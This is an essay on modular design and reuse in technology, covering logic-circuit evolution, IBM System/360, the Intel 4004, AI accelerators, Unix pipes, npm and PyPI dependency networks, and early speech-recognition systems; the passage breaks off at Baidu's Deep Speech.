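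Digital organisms can evolve solutions that the researchers who set up their environment did not plan. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior in Digital Organisms* describes Avida programs that evolved a way to count their steps. This surprised the researchers, who had not designed a task that needed a measure of distance.

### Several inventors at once

Suyama and Sato (2020), in *Investigation into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, reran Arthur and Polak's simulation with a modified copy of the original program and 16 needs. With one simulated inventor, they reproduced the earlier results. They then let two, four or eight inventors work at once and share every circuit they kept. Within 100,000 rounds, a lone inventor met all 16 needs in none of 20 runs, pairs in 2 of 20, groups of four in 11 of 19, and groups of eight in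 all 20.

These figures overstate the groups' performance, because eight inventors make eight attempts in each round. The groups of eight took about 52,700 rounds on average, or some 421,000 attempts, over four times as many as a lone inventor was allowed. Suyama and Sato found that the rate at which new functions accumulated rose less than proportionally with the number of inventors. The inventors shared finished circuits but did not otherwise help one another, so the result is weak evidence about teams that divide up a problem.

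New functions again came in bursts, separated by plateaus. Suyama and Sato suggest that a key circuit makes many combinations possible, which the inventors then use up, but they warn that they noticed the pattern only after the fact. In a mathematical model of combination from *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019), the number of items grows slowly for a long time and then suddenly explodes, because each new item can be used in later combinations. The equations allow this number to become infinite in a finite time, which is impossible for real technologies.

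### From logic circuits to real inventions

Arthur and Polak's simulation can't test the claim that all new technologies are combinations of old ones, because the program could only make new circuits by combining existing ones. Evidence for the general claim has to come from history, where it can be almost too easy to find. Nearly every machine contains or uses something older, but that doesn't show that combining made it new. *A New Classification of Technologies* (2017) points to another source of invention, in which people apply experience from one field to another by analogy.

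Logic circuits are also unusually easy to combine. Any output can feed any input, whereas Arthur doubts that a computer could make sense of combining papermaking with the Haber process, a way of making ammonia. The computer could also calculate exactly what each new circuit did without a prototype. And because NAND gates can produce any logic function, every need on the list had a solution from the start, while a real inventor may work for years without knowing whether a solution exists.

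In other ways the program was at a disadvantage. It combined parts at random, while inventors often have a reason to think two things will fit together. Ernest Lawrence, for example, understood why the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, should work before he built it. He combined a known method of speeding up particles with the known ability of magnets to bend their paths into circles.

The program also discarded any circuit that did not bring it closer to meeting a current need. An engineer who plans several steps ahead may build a component that is useless until others exist, and may persuade someone to pay for it. Arthur suggests that radar might not have developed without radio and the demand for radio communication. The simulation makes this kind of dependence plausible for a search without foresight. Whether it holds for human engineers depends on whether anyone would have paid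 to develop amplifiers and wave generators for radar alone.

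## Computer hardware: modules, general processors and specialised chips

Every new component costs money to design, but the design cost per product is small if many products use the component. In computer hardware, this has favoured general processors at some times and specialised chips at others. It also helps explain why manufacturers divide computers into modules.

### System/360 and its interfaces

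In the early 1960s IBM sold four main lines of computer, for small and large businesses and for small and large scientific users. The lines were incompatible with each other, as Computer History Wiki's *IBM System/360* explains, so IBM had to support four sets of operating systems and programming tools. A customer who outgrew one machine might have to rewrite all its programs for the next.

On 7 April 1964 IBM announced System/360, a single family of computers for all these customers. According to Invention & Technology's *The Ancient History of System/360*, IBM spent five billion dollars developing it "to make every existing IBM computer obsolete".

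The family depended on two fixed interfaces. One was the instruction set, the list of basic processor operations, such as adding two numbers, that a program can use. Until then, according to the University of Auckland, a computer's architecture described that machine's hardware. IBM instead specified what each instruction must do and let the designers of each model decide how. A small model could add two 32-bit numbers in four steps of 8 bits each and a large one in a single step, but the same program ran on both and gave the same answer.

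The other interface was the standard connection between the processor and its peripherals, such as printers, tape drives and disk drives. A customer could add a disk drive without changing the processor, or buy a faster processor and keep the programs. IBM says that customers bought more than 1,000 systems in the first month, and that by 1989 products based on the architecture and its extensions brought in more than half of the company's revenue.

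The same connection let customers buy peripherals from other companies. IBM's 2311 disk drive, which stored 7.25 megabytes on a removable disk pack, had a standard IBM interface. The Computer History Museum credits this interface with creating an industry of "plug-compatible" drives from companies such as Memorex and Control Data. These companies had to match the signals at the plug, but they didn't need to know how IBM's processor worked. Former IBM employees started many of the new peripheral makers, according to Baldwin and Henkel. The interfaces were too simple to patent, so IBM could only sue after rivals had attached their devices. It won most of the legal arguments, but by then the rivals were well established and customers expected open interfaces.

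In *Design Rules* (2000), the business scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark trace the break-up of the computer industry to the design of System/360. More than 200 firms had entered the industry by 1980, and four-fifths of them made modules rather than whole systems. The timing is consistent with their account, but this is evidence from only one industry, and IBM's high prices for peripherals also gave rivals a reason to enter.

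### What modules are worth

Baldwin and Clark also built a mathematical model of why modules are worth having. To see the idea behind it, suppose a redesigned computer has a processor worth $3 million more to its maker than the old one, and a memory worth $4 million less. If the two are inseparable, the maker has to reject the new design, because it is worth $1 million less overall. If they are modules, the maker can combine the new processor with the old memory and gain $3 million.

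To generalise this, let X be the value of a new design minus the value of the existing one. The maker doesn't know X in advance. Baldwin and Clark assume that it follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, which measures how widely the results vary. The maker keeps the old design whenever X is negative, so its expected gain is the average of X with every negative value replaced by zero, which is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ.

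Now divide the design into J equal modules whose results are independent. When independent quantities are added together, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up too. If the total variance is still σ², each module has a variance of σ²/J and a standard deviation of σ/√J. The maker decides on each module separately and expects to gain about 0.4σ/√J from it. The expected gain from all J modules is

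J × 0.4σ/√J = 0.4σ√J

The expected gain grows with the square root of the number of modules. If the standard deviation (σ) for the whole computer is $10 million, redesigning it as a single unit has an expected gain of about $4 million. If the computer has 25 modules, each has a standard deviation of $2 million and an expected gain of $0.8 million, so the total expected gain is $20 million, five times as much.

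The maker can also try several versions of a module and keep the best. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, Clark and Baldwin (2002) use Q(k) for the expected best result of k attempts made in parallel. If the old design is always available as a fallback, Q(k) is about 0.40 standard deviations for one attempt, 0.68 for two and 1.54 for ten. In the same example, the expected gains before any costs are:

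| Attempts at each design | One whole design | 25 modules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.0 million | $19.9 million |
| 2 | $6.8 million | $34.1 million |
| 10 | $15.4 million | $76.9 million |

In a thought experiment based on System/360, Baldwin and Clark found that a modular system could be worth 25 or more times as much as a comparable undivided one. Their formula gives almost exactly that ratio if the maker tries 25 versions of each of 25 modules but only one version of the whole. That comparison would favour the modular system, because it would involve far more design work. If the maker tries as many versions of the whole as of each module, the ratio is five.

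Modules also add costs, because somebody has to work out the design rules that let them fit together. Gamba and Fusari (2009), in *Valuing modularity as a real option*, note that this cost usually rises with the number of modules. Suppose each module in the example adds $400,000 to the cost of the design rules. With one attempt per module, and ignoring the cost of the attempts, the net gain peaks at roughly $10 million with about 25 modules. At 100 modules, the design rules cost as much as the maker expects to gain.

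Some modules are also much easier to replace than others. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, call a module hidden if decisions inside it don't affect other modules, and visible if it sets rules the others must follow. Gamba and Fusari point out that the owner of a personal computer can usually replace just the graphics card, but a new processor usually needs a new motherboard, the circuit board that connects the parts.

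The square-root result depends heavily on the modules' outcomes being independent. If all the modules always turned out well or badly together, dividing the design would add nothing. σ is also hard to estimate, because there is no market data on how much the value of past disk-drive designs varied. The model's dollar figures are only illustrations, but it gives good reason to expect modules to be most valuable where results are uncertain and attempts are cheap.

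### Busicom's calculators and the Intel 4004

In 1969 the Japanese calculator maker Busicom asked Intel, a memory-chip company less than a year old, to make a set of custom chips for a range of advanced calculators. *The Intel 4004 Microprocessor* (Aspray, 1997) describes how the project changed. Busicom's engineer Masatoshi Shima had already completed most of the logic. His design used stored programs to customise each model, but it had complicated instructions and separate circuits to control the peripherals.

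Intel's Ted Hoff thought these chips would be too expensive. He had been using a PDP-8, a small computer with a few simple instructions that relied on long programs for anything complicated, and he proposed a similar processor for Busicom. It would need more memory to hold its programs, but Intel specialised in cheap memory. The same processor could do the arithmetic, check the keyboard and run the display, so programs would replace several specialised circuits.

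By October 1969 Shima had reduced his design to 12 chips with an average of more than 2,000 transistors each. Hoff offered four kinds of chip: a processor with an estimated 1,900 transistors, a program memory, a data memory and a simple shift register, which stores bits and moves them along in order. Busicom's managers chose Hoff's plan. The sets that Intel sent for testing in 1971 contained nine chips each, including four program memories and one processor, so the plan saved more design work than hardware.

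Robert Noyce, Intel's president, recalled that the company had only four or five circuit designers. People at his previous company had estimated that large-scale chips would eventually require ten new circuit designs a day, at a time when designing one took a year. Noyce and Hoff later wrote that as circuits grew more complex, each would cost more to design and have fewer uses. A programmable chip avoided this because many products could share its design. They called the microprocessor "a very necessary invention", but Aspray disagrees. The industry could also have tried to make custom chips cheaper to design, for example with computer-aided design. Engineers at several other companies had also independently thought of putting a computer on a chip.

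Hoff's plan was also far from finished. Shima complained that it lacked decimal operations and a keyboard interface, and he worked with Intel's Stanley Mazor to correct its shortcomings. Federico Faggin then completed the logic, designed the circuits and laid out the chips.

Busicom used a specialised chip as well. It hired another American company, Mostek, for the small-business calculators that its Osaka factory made in large numbers. By 1970 a single Mostek chip with fixed logic ran a desktop calculator. The programmable set went into a more varied range of products, including billing machines, cash registers and teller machines. Hoff doubted that the chip's generality had much economic value for Busicom, except that having fewer designs increased the production of each.

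The chip's generality was worth much more to Intel once it could sell to other customers. Busicom had exclusive rights at first, but in 1971 it needed lower prices, and Intel gave them in return for permission to sell elsewhere. Some of Intel's marketing staff were unimpressed, and one pointed out that minicomputer sales totalled about 20,000 and that Intel would be lucky to get a tenth of them. Intel instead found customers who wanted to control other equipment, such as test instruments and medical devices. Industries with unrelated products could share a processor as they had once shared machine tools. *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned* (Bresnahan, 2019) applies Rosenberg's idea of technological convergence to computing.

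The 4004 was itself made of specialised circuits. Its final version had 2,300 transistors, which formed an adder for 4-bit numbers, an accumulator that held running totals and 16 registers for temporary storage, among other parts. The adder couldn't store a program or check a keyboard. The chip was general because a program could use these few circuits in any order, as often as needed.

This flexibility made the chip slow. Adding two 4-bit numbers, enough for one decimal digit each, took about 11 millionths of a second. An eight-digit sum therefore took about 88 millionths of a second, plus the time to fetch and store the digits. A specialised circuit could have an adder for every digit and finish sooner, but a person pressing keys would not have noticed the difference.

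### Why specialised processors returned

For decades after the 4004, customers who wanted more speed could usually wait for a better general processor. Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth argue that this continued because better processors attracted more buyers, whose money paid for the next improvement. In their account, performance for the price improved by 48 per cent a year at its peak but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013.

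The slowdown let specialised chips keep their lead for longer. A general processor that improves by 48 per cent a year catches up with a chip twice as fast in less than two years. At 8 per cent a year it needs nine. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many specialised chips a user would have to build before the investment paid off:

| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | General processors improve 48% a year | General processors improve 8% a year |
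|---|---|---|
| 100 times | about 83,000 chips | about 15,000 chips |
| 2 times | about 1,000,000 chips | about 81,000 chips |

In a simplified version of Thompson and Spanuth's model, a specialised chip is worthwhile when n × s is greater than F, where F is the cost of designing the chip, n is the number of copies used, and s is the amount each copy saves compared with doing the same work on general processors. They put the cost of creating a specialised chip with the leading technology of 2018 at about $80 million. To recover that, the user needs more than 80,000 copies if each saves $1,000 over its life, or more than 8,000 if each saves $10,000. Slower progress in general processors makes s larger, because each specialised chip stays ahead for more of its life. Demand also has to last long enough for the user to build and use all n copies.

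Computations gain most from specialised hardware when they consist of many calculations that can run at the same time, follow a regular pattern, need little access to memory and tolerate low precision. Databases fit this description poorly, so they have gained little from such hardware even though they have a huge market.

The most common specialised processor is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers first developed to draw images. In Thompson and Spanuth's comparison, a GPU runs at about a third of the clock speed of a typical general processor but can do about 100 times as many calculations in each cycle, so it can do about 33 times as much if it is always busy. Nvidia, the leading GPU manufacturer, estimated in 2017 that its chips ran one image-recognition network more than 35 times as fast as general processors did. A program whose steps must run one after another gains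 far less. If a GPU can't speed up the work that takes up a tenth of a program's running time, the whole program can run at most ten times as fast.

### AI accelerators in 2025 and 2026

Neural networks are well suited to specialised hardware because most of their work consists of multiplying numbers by weights and adding the results. Chips designed or adapted for this are called AI accelerators. Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, is a more specialised example than the GPU. Google began using the first version in its data centres in 2015. It had a grid of 65,536 multipliers. Each multiplier held a weight, multiplied an incoming number by it, added the product to a running total and passed the total to its neighbour. The chip therefore didn't have to store and fetch every intermediate result, which a general processor often has to do.

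By 2025 the largest AI developers needed enough of these chips to justify new designs. That October, Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, and OpenAI announced that it was designing its own accelerator with the chip company Broadcom, to be deployed from late 2026. Amazon and Microsoft have also developed accelerators. Anthropic's plan alone is about as large as the million chips that Thompson and Spanuth calculated would justify a specialised design with only a twofold advantage when general processors were improving fastest. The comparison is rough, because leading-edge chips have become more expensive to design since 2018.

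Thompson and Spanuth also foresaw that many small users might collectively need a specialised chip but fail to organise its development. They suggested that cloud companies could solve this by paying for the chip and renting it out. Google does this with its TPUs, so developers can use them without designing or buying a chip.

They underestimated how quickly manufacturers would keep shrinking transistors. They cited a forecast that "5-nanometre" chips would be in large-scale production by 2026, but Apple was selling phones with such chips in 2020, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometre chips in late 2025. This error only slightly weakens their main argument, because accelerators benefit from smaller transistors too.

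Like a lathe, an AI accelerator is specialised in its operations rather than its products. The same accelerator can run a language model and then an image generator, once someone loads different weights. Engineers could also build one model's weights permanently into a chip's circuits. This could save time and energy, but demand for fast multiplication has lasted much longer than demand for any particular model, and the chip would lose most of its value when users moved to a newer one.

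Accelerators still need general processors to run the operating system and send them tasks. Nvidia's 2026 Vera Rubin platform combines a general processor, Vera, with a GPU, Rubin.

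## Unix tools and networks of software packages

Software parts cost almost nothing to copy. Once someone has written a program that sorts lists, millions of people can use it, so programmers have a strong reason to divide software into small parts and reuse them. On Unix, users join whole programs with pipes. Programmers also build other people's code into their own programs as packages.

### Pipes

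Researchers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, began developing the Unix operating system in 1969. Many of its tools are small programs that do one job, such as sorting lines or finding the lines that contain a given word. They read and write plain text. A pipe, typed as a vertical bar between two commands, sends the output of the first program straight to the second as input. For example, `sort names | uniq` sorts the names in a file alphabetically and then removes repeats. Without the pipe, the user would have to save the sorted list in a second file and run `uniq` on that.

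Neither program contains instructions for dealing with the other. Their interface is text divided into lines, so a user can combine programs whose authors never met or planned for the combination.

Doug McIlroy, a researcher at Bell Labs, had suggested something similar in a memo dated 11 October 1964, before Unix existed. He wanted to connect programs like "garden hose", adding another segment whenever the data needed further processing. According to Bell Labs, its staff at the time mostly ran programs in batches on large IBM machines. A smaller computer copied punched cards onto tape for the main machine and printed the results from another tape.

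In an interview published by USENIX (2016), McIlroy traced the idea to his interest in coroutines, pieces of a program that take turns running and pass data to each other. His colleague Joe Ossanna meant to include such connections in Multics, an earlier operating system, but Bell Labs withdrew from the project. McIlroy then repeatedly urged the Unix developers to add them, and Ken Thompson eventually did. Bell Labs' *Connecting streams like a garden hose* also gives Dartmouth some of the credit. According to *The Origin of Pipes*, the Unix manual first mentioned pipes in February 1973, more than eight years after the memo.

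### Knuth's program and McIlroy's pipeline

In 1986 Jon Bentley, a columnist for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, asked the computer scientist Donald Knuth for a program that would print the most common words in a file and how many times each occurred. Bentley wanted to demonstrate WEB, Knuth's system for "literate programming". Bentley (1986) explained in *Programming Pearls* that most programmers organise a program for the convenience of the compiler, the software that translates it for the machine, but a literate program is designed for human readers. The next month's column, *A Literate Program* (Bentley, Knuth and McIlroy, 1986), contained Knuth's program and McIlroy's review of it.

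Knuth wrote every part himself, and the result filled about seven pages of the magazine. The program reads one word at a time and looks it up in a dictionary that starts empty. The program adds the word if it is new, and in either case increases its count by one. The dictionary stores words as branching paths of letters, so "be", "bet" and "bent" share their first two letters. After reading the whole file, the program sorts the words by count. Most words in a text are rare, so Knuth kept a separate list for each count below 200, and only the more common words needed a slower sorting step.

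McIlroy solved the same problem with six Unix commands joined by pipes. The table follows them through the text "The cat saw the dog. The dog ran." when the user asks for the two most common words:

| Command | What it does | Lines after this step |
|---|---|---|
| `tr -cs` | Replaces everything between words with a line break | The, cat, saw, the, dog, The, dog, ran |
| `tr A-Z a-z` | Changes capitals to small letters | the, cat, saw, the, dog, the, dog, ran |
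| `sort` | Sorts the lines alphabetically, which brings identical words together | cat, dog, dog, ran, saw, the, the, the |
| `uniq -c` | Replaces each run of identical lines with one copy and a count | 1 cat, 2 dog, 1 ran, 1 saw, 3 the |
| `sort -rn` | Sorts by number, largest first | 3 the, 2 dog, 1 saw, 1 ran, 1 cat |
| `sed 2q` | Prints two lines and stops | 3 the, 2 dog |

No single command in McIlroy's pipeline can count how often each word appears in a text. `uniq` compares only neighbouring lines, so it would miss most repeats if `sort` did not first put identical lines together. He wrote the pipeline on the spot, and it worked first time. It took 30 seconds to process a 10,000-word file on a computer of the day.

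His main objection to Knuth's program was that people rarely need to do this exact task but often need to do a similar one. In the pipeline, a user who wants the rarest words can delete the "r" in the fifth command. Someone had chosen a harder variation, involving pairs of words, to show the limits of pipelines. Spinellis solved it with three extra commands in *Was Knuth Really Framed by Jon Bentley?*

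McIlroy also showed how to improve the pipeline one part at a time. Sorting took nearly all of its running time. He estimated that the pipeline would run about twice as fast if `sort` discarded duplicates and kept counts as it went. If that wasn't enough, a programmer could replace the first sort with a counting program, perhaps using Knuth's dictionary, and keep the commands for changing capitals and for the final sort. He expected this to make the pipeline about ten times as fast.

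### The case for Knuth

Van Wyk (1987) noted in *Literate Programming* that Bentley had set the problem to get a "real" example of WEB. A six-line pipeline would have been useless for that. Chen (2011), in *Revisiting Knuth and McIlroy's word count programs*, says that McIlroy in effect changed the subject. McIlroy did find Knuth's program convincing as a demonstration of WEB. Bentley accepted responsibility for the choice of problem and pointed out that Knuth had solved the one he was given. According to Spinellis, who prefers pipelines, McIlroy seems to have admitted at some point that his criticism was unfair.

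Knuth's program also did more than the pipeline. It listed words with equal counts alphabetically, whereas a current version of `sort` would put the three tied words in the example in reverse order. It warned the user if it had shortened a very long word or run out of memory. It stored each different word once, while the pipeline had to sort every occurrence, which McIlroy agreed was potentially less efficient. But Knuth had provided memory for only about 128,000 numbers, and McIlroy calculated that the Bible could need half a million, so the program would probably have had to ignore some words that appear late in the text.

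The pipeline was short because other people had already written `tr`, `sort`, `uniq` and `sed`. It also needed a computer with Unix, whereas Knuth's program needed only a compiler for a common programming language. But counting all the work of writing the tools against this one task would be unfair, because Unix users used them for thousands of tasks, much as the buyers of a microprocessor share the cost of designing it.

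The tools developed much like Brown and Sharpe's machine tools. According to McIlroy, programmers wrote each one for a particular need and later separated it from that application. `sort` could not originally sort by number or in reverse, and programmers added these options after repeatedly needing them. The available tools also influenced how people thought about the problem. In a small poll of well-known programmers, McIlroy found that all those with Unix experience suggested sorting the words, and nobody else did.

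### Packages that use other packages

A package is a bundle of code that someone publishes for other programmers to use. It has a name, a version number and a list of the other packages it needs. When a programmer installs it, a program called a package manager downloads those packages too, then the packages that they need, and so on. Strangers therefore choose most of the packages that a programmer installs, whereas the user of a pipeline chooses every program in it. The largest collection of packages is npm, for the JavaScript language, and the main one for Python is PyPI.

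A package's direct dependencies are those on its own list. Its indirect dependencies are the further packages that those need. Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Original Sin of npm*, give the example of a package called dom-typer, which lists @babel/polyfill and marked. The first of these lists core-js and regenerator-runtime. A request for one package therefore brings in five:

| Package | Direct dependencies | All dependencies | Packages that depend on it |
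|---|---|---|---|
| dom-typer | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| @babel/polyfill | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| marked | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| core-js | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| regenerator-runtime | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The last two columns both add up to six because each counts every dependency once. The first shows how much other people's code a programmer has to trust, and is highest for dom-typer. The second shows how far a fault can spread, and is highest for core-js and regenerator-runtime. Neither of these is on dom-typer's list, so its author may never have heard of them.

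### How large the networks have become

Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, traced the dependencies among all 676,539 packages in npm as of April 2018. The average number of direct dependencies rose only from 1.3 in 2011 to 2.8 in 2018, but by 2018 the average package depended, directly or indirectly, on about 80 others. More than 134,000 packages depended on each of the five most widely used packages, and about 166,000, a quarter of the collection, depended on the top one.

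They also looked at maintainers, the people with permission to publish new versions of a package. Anyone who installed an average package was trusting about 40 of them, and 20 maintainers could together have affected more than half of npm. The paper also reports that an average package had about 230 others depending on it. This is puzzling, because over the same set of packages the average number of dependents must equal the average number of dependencies, for the same reason that the two columns above have the same total.

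More recent studies measure different things, so their results can't simply be read as a continuation of these figures. Robinson and colleagues took a random sample of 1,077,946 packages from npm's list of September 2023. About 61 per cent had at least one dependency, and 21.6 per cent had a known security flaw somewhere in their network. Half of all cases came from 23 flaws. Removing the 20 most common flaws would eliminate 47 per cent of cases but rid only 16 per cent of the affected packages of all known flaws, because many packages inherit several at once. The study also counted a flaw even if the program never ran the faulty code.

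For PyPI, *PyPitfall* (2025) reports an average of 2.6 direct and 129.6 indirect dependencies. The second figure counts a package again every time it appears in the network, so it greatly overstates how many different packages an installation brings in. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, used a smaller sample of 50 popular projects from each of ten collections, including these six:

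| Collection | Average direct dependencies | Average indirect dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Maven (Java) | 5.4 | 74.9 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 30.9 | 52.8 |
| Go Modules (Go) | 7.7 | 27.3 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 13.7 | 15.1 |
| PyPI (Python) | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| CocoaPods (Apple devices) | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The Java projects had more indirect dependencies than the npm projects, although programmers often blame npm's long dependency lists on its many tiny packages. Arafat links this to Java's large frameworks, since adding one as a dependency can bring in dozens of packages. CocoaPods projects needed few packages because Apple's systems already supply most of what they use. The npm figures include packages that only a project's developers need, so they are higher than the number ordinary users need.

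*Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) estimates which PyPI packages matter most. It scores each package's maintenance from 0 to 10, based on recent activity. In its model, the effect of a change in a package's score is the size of the change multiplied by the number of packages that include it, counting itself. In the dom-typer network, raising core-js's score from 4 to 10 would have an effect of 6 × 3 = 18, while the same improvement to dom-typer would have an effect of 6.

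In a snapshot of 718,750 packages from February 2026, 730 accounted for about 80 per cent of the total possible effect. Of these, 311 appeared to have only one maintainer each. Donations do not closely follow this pattern. The packages whose owners had received donations through GitHub Sponsors, 20,433 in all, accounted for only 28 per cent of the possible improvement. The model is crude, since it treats all dependencies as equally important and gives small, finished packages a low score, but it still shows that the collection relies heavily on a few packages.

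### Two failures and the problem of versions

In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu withdrew his packages from npm after its managers transferred the name of one of them to a company. Another of his packages was left-pad, a few lines of code that add spaces or other characters to the start of a text. Few programmers had chosen it themselves, but widely used tools depended on it indirectly. Zimmermann and colleagues recount that its removal made a large percentage of all packages unavailable.

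Programs that already had a copy of left-pad kept working, but new installations failed. Another programmer published an equivalent within minutes, but it had a new version number, and some packages required exactly the old one. Installations kept failing until npm restored the original a few hours later. Left-pad was a module in the sense that anyone could write a substitute, but the exact version number had become part of its interface.

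In September 2025, an attacker used a fake support email to trick one maintainer into giving up access to his npm account, then published altered versions of 18 packages. Together, these packages had more than two billion downloads a week. The altered code was designed to divert cryptocurrency payments. The maintainer and npm removed the altered versions within hours, and the known thefts were small.

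Many packages accept any compatible newer version of a dependency, so a new installation could pick up the altered code without anyone choosing it. A project that specified exact earlier versions was safe, but Zimmermann and colleagues point out that such a project also doesn't receive a security fix until someone updates its list of dependencies. A finished subassembly in Simon's watch stays finished, whereas the maintainer of a package can change it at any time, and its users have to decide whether to accept the change.

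### Do programmers who use AI import fewer packages?

A language model can write a function like left-pad in seconds, so programmers might stop using packages for small jobs. The available evidence does not show whether they have.

The largest relevant study, *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025), examined 26,760 changes that coding agents had proposed to popular projects. Coding agents are language models in programs that let them make changes to software over many steps. About 22 per cent of the proposed changes included a new instruction to use code from an outside package, but only 1.3 per cent added a package to the project's list of dependencies. The agents often used packages that the project already had and rarely brought in new ones.

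Twist and Zhang contrast the agents with human programmers, who commonly add dependencies, but they did not measure human changes to the same projects. A low rate of new dependencies may be normal in established software, where most changes are small. The agents may also have had trouble installing packages, as Twist and Zhang suggest.

The count may be too low. In JavaScript and its close relative TypeScript, where packages are especially popular, the researchers found new dependencies in only nine of 7,480 changes. Those nine added more than ten packages each on average, which looks more like the start of a new project than an ordinary addition. Their software searched the fragments of files that each change altered, and it may have missed cases where an agent added a single line to an existing list. Agents have also improved a great deal since the data ended in November 2025.

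*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) argues that AI assistants replace some of the direct contact between programmers and the makers of free software, which reduces what the makers gain from sharing it. This could happen even if programmers used more packages than before. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), a survey of 57 practitioners, respondents reported learning about available packages from AI, which could increase package use.

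Any decline would probably begin with the smallest packages. A model can easily write a function that pads text, but a large package for scientific calculation contains years of testing and correction that a programmer would have to repeat. A project that has its own copy of a small function also has to maintain it. The project can't lose the function when someone withdraws a package, but it also won't receive the fix when someone else finds a mistake.

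## Speech recognition and driving: separate stages against one trained network

Each part of a speech recogniser passes on a guess, unlike `sort` in McIlroy's word-counting pipeline, which puts every line in the right place for `uniq`. The sound alone may not show whether a speaker said "till" or "tell". For about forty years, engineers divided the work among specialised programs and combined the programs' guesses. Around 2014 they began to replace most of those programs with one trained network. Makers of self-driving cars have since moved in the same direction but kept more of the separate parts.

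### Hearsay-II and Harpy

In 1971 the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, began a five-year programme to build computers that could understand connected speech. Raj Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* lists the programme's goals. A system had to handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words from many speakers, misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of sentences, and use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech. Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University produced two systems, Hearsay-II and Harpy, which both answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts.

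Hearsay-II consisted of about a dozen programs called knowledge sources, which communicated only through a shared database called the blackboard. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, traces how the system processed the spoken question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" One source cut the recording into short segments and compared each with 98 speech sounds. Another grouped the segments into types of syllable, and a third looked up words that contained those syllables, typically finding about 50 candidates at each position. Other sources joined neighbouring words into phrases and checked them against a grammar. They also predicted which words might come before or after a promising phrase and tested these predictions against the recording.

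No source called another directly. Each became ready to run when an entry it could use appeared on the blackboard, and a scheduler ran the most promising one first. In one test this ordering gave an error rate of 29 per cent, compared with 48 per cent when the sources ran in no particular order, and it took less than half the processing time. The final version ran the first few steps in a fixed sequence because their results were too unreliable to guide the search.

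Harpy used the same method of cutting up the sound and the same grammar, but it combined the rest of its knowledge before anybody spoke. People and a compiler wrote its network, which was a map of every sentence the grammar allowed rather than a neural network. Erman and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny grammar in which a speaker can say "please help" followed by "me" or "us", or "please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something". Each of the six possible sentences is a path through the network. The compiler then replaced every word with its possible pronunciations and adjusted the sounds where two words met. Compiling the full grammar took 13 hours of computing and produced 15,000 nodes.

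To recognise a sentence, Harpy looked for the path that best matched the recording. It worked from left to right, kept every path whose score was close to the best so far and dropped the rest. It typically compared only about 3 per cent of the nodes with the sound.

Erman and colleagues reproduce the results from the end of the programme in 1976:

| System | Test sentences | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
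|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 76% | 92 |

HWIM and SDC came from other organisations and had different tasks, so only the first two rows are directly comparable. Harpy was the only system that clearly met the goals. Its lead in accuracy over Hearsay-II is less certain than it looks, because Hearsay-II's 9 per cent error rate comes from two mistakes in 22 sentences, and one fewer would have put the systems level. However, Reddy gives Hearsay-II an error rate of 16 per cent on about 100 sentences that its developers had used in training. The difference in computing is much clearer, since Harpy needed only a third as much.

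Erman and colleagues thought three things explained Harpy's accuracy. It ran efficiently enough to keep doubtful paths open for longer, so it was less likely to discard the right one. It also had better rules for how sounds change between words, which Hearsay-II could have used too. And its developers had tuned it more thoroughly, partly because each test took little computing time. So the contest doesn't show that one network is inherently more accurate than cooperating programs.

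Hearsay-II was much easier to change than Harpy. A researcher could add or remove a knowledge source without changing the others. Any new kind of knowledge in Harpy had to fit its network format, and a richer grammar made the network very large. But the common format of Hearsay-II's blackboard didn't suit most sources, which needed their own ways of storing data. Attempts to make them do their internal work on the blackboard either failed or made them intolerably slow.

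### Three models and a search

The design that became standard after Harpy had three main parts. An acoustic model estimated how well each short slice of sound fitted each phoneme, or basic speech sound. A pronunciation dictionary listed the phonemes in each word, such as the three in "knife". A language model estimated how likely a sequence of words was, whatever the sound. A search program then looked for the word sequence W that gave the highest value of

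P(sound | W) × P(W)

The acoustic model and dictionary supplied the first term, the probability of the recorded sound if the speaker said W. The language model supplied the second. Suppose a recording fits "a nice cream" 1.2 times as well as "an ice cream", but the language model gives "an ice cream" 50 times the probability. The combined score for "an ice cream" is then about 42 times that for "a nice cream".

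*No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) points out that developers trained the three models separately. People maintained the dictionary by hand, and a further step converted spoken forms into written ones, such as "twenty-five" into "25".

The parts were largely modular. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, recount that neural networks were first used in speech recognition to replace older statistical methods inside the acoustic model and the language model. The rest of the design stayed as it was. A company could also fit a new language model for a use such as medical dictation and keep the same acoustic model.

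### From sound to letters

End-to-end training adjusts one whole network at once, from raw input to final output. Hannun, Case and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu applied it to speech recognition in *Deep Speech* (2014). Their network took in the strength of each sound frequency over time and gave a probability for every letter at each moment. It needed neither a pronunciation dictionary nor phonemes.

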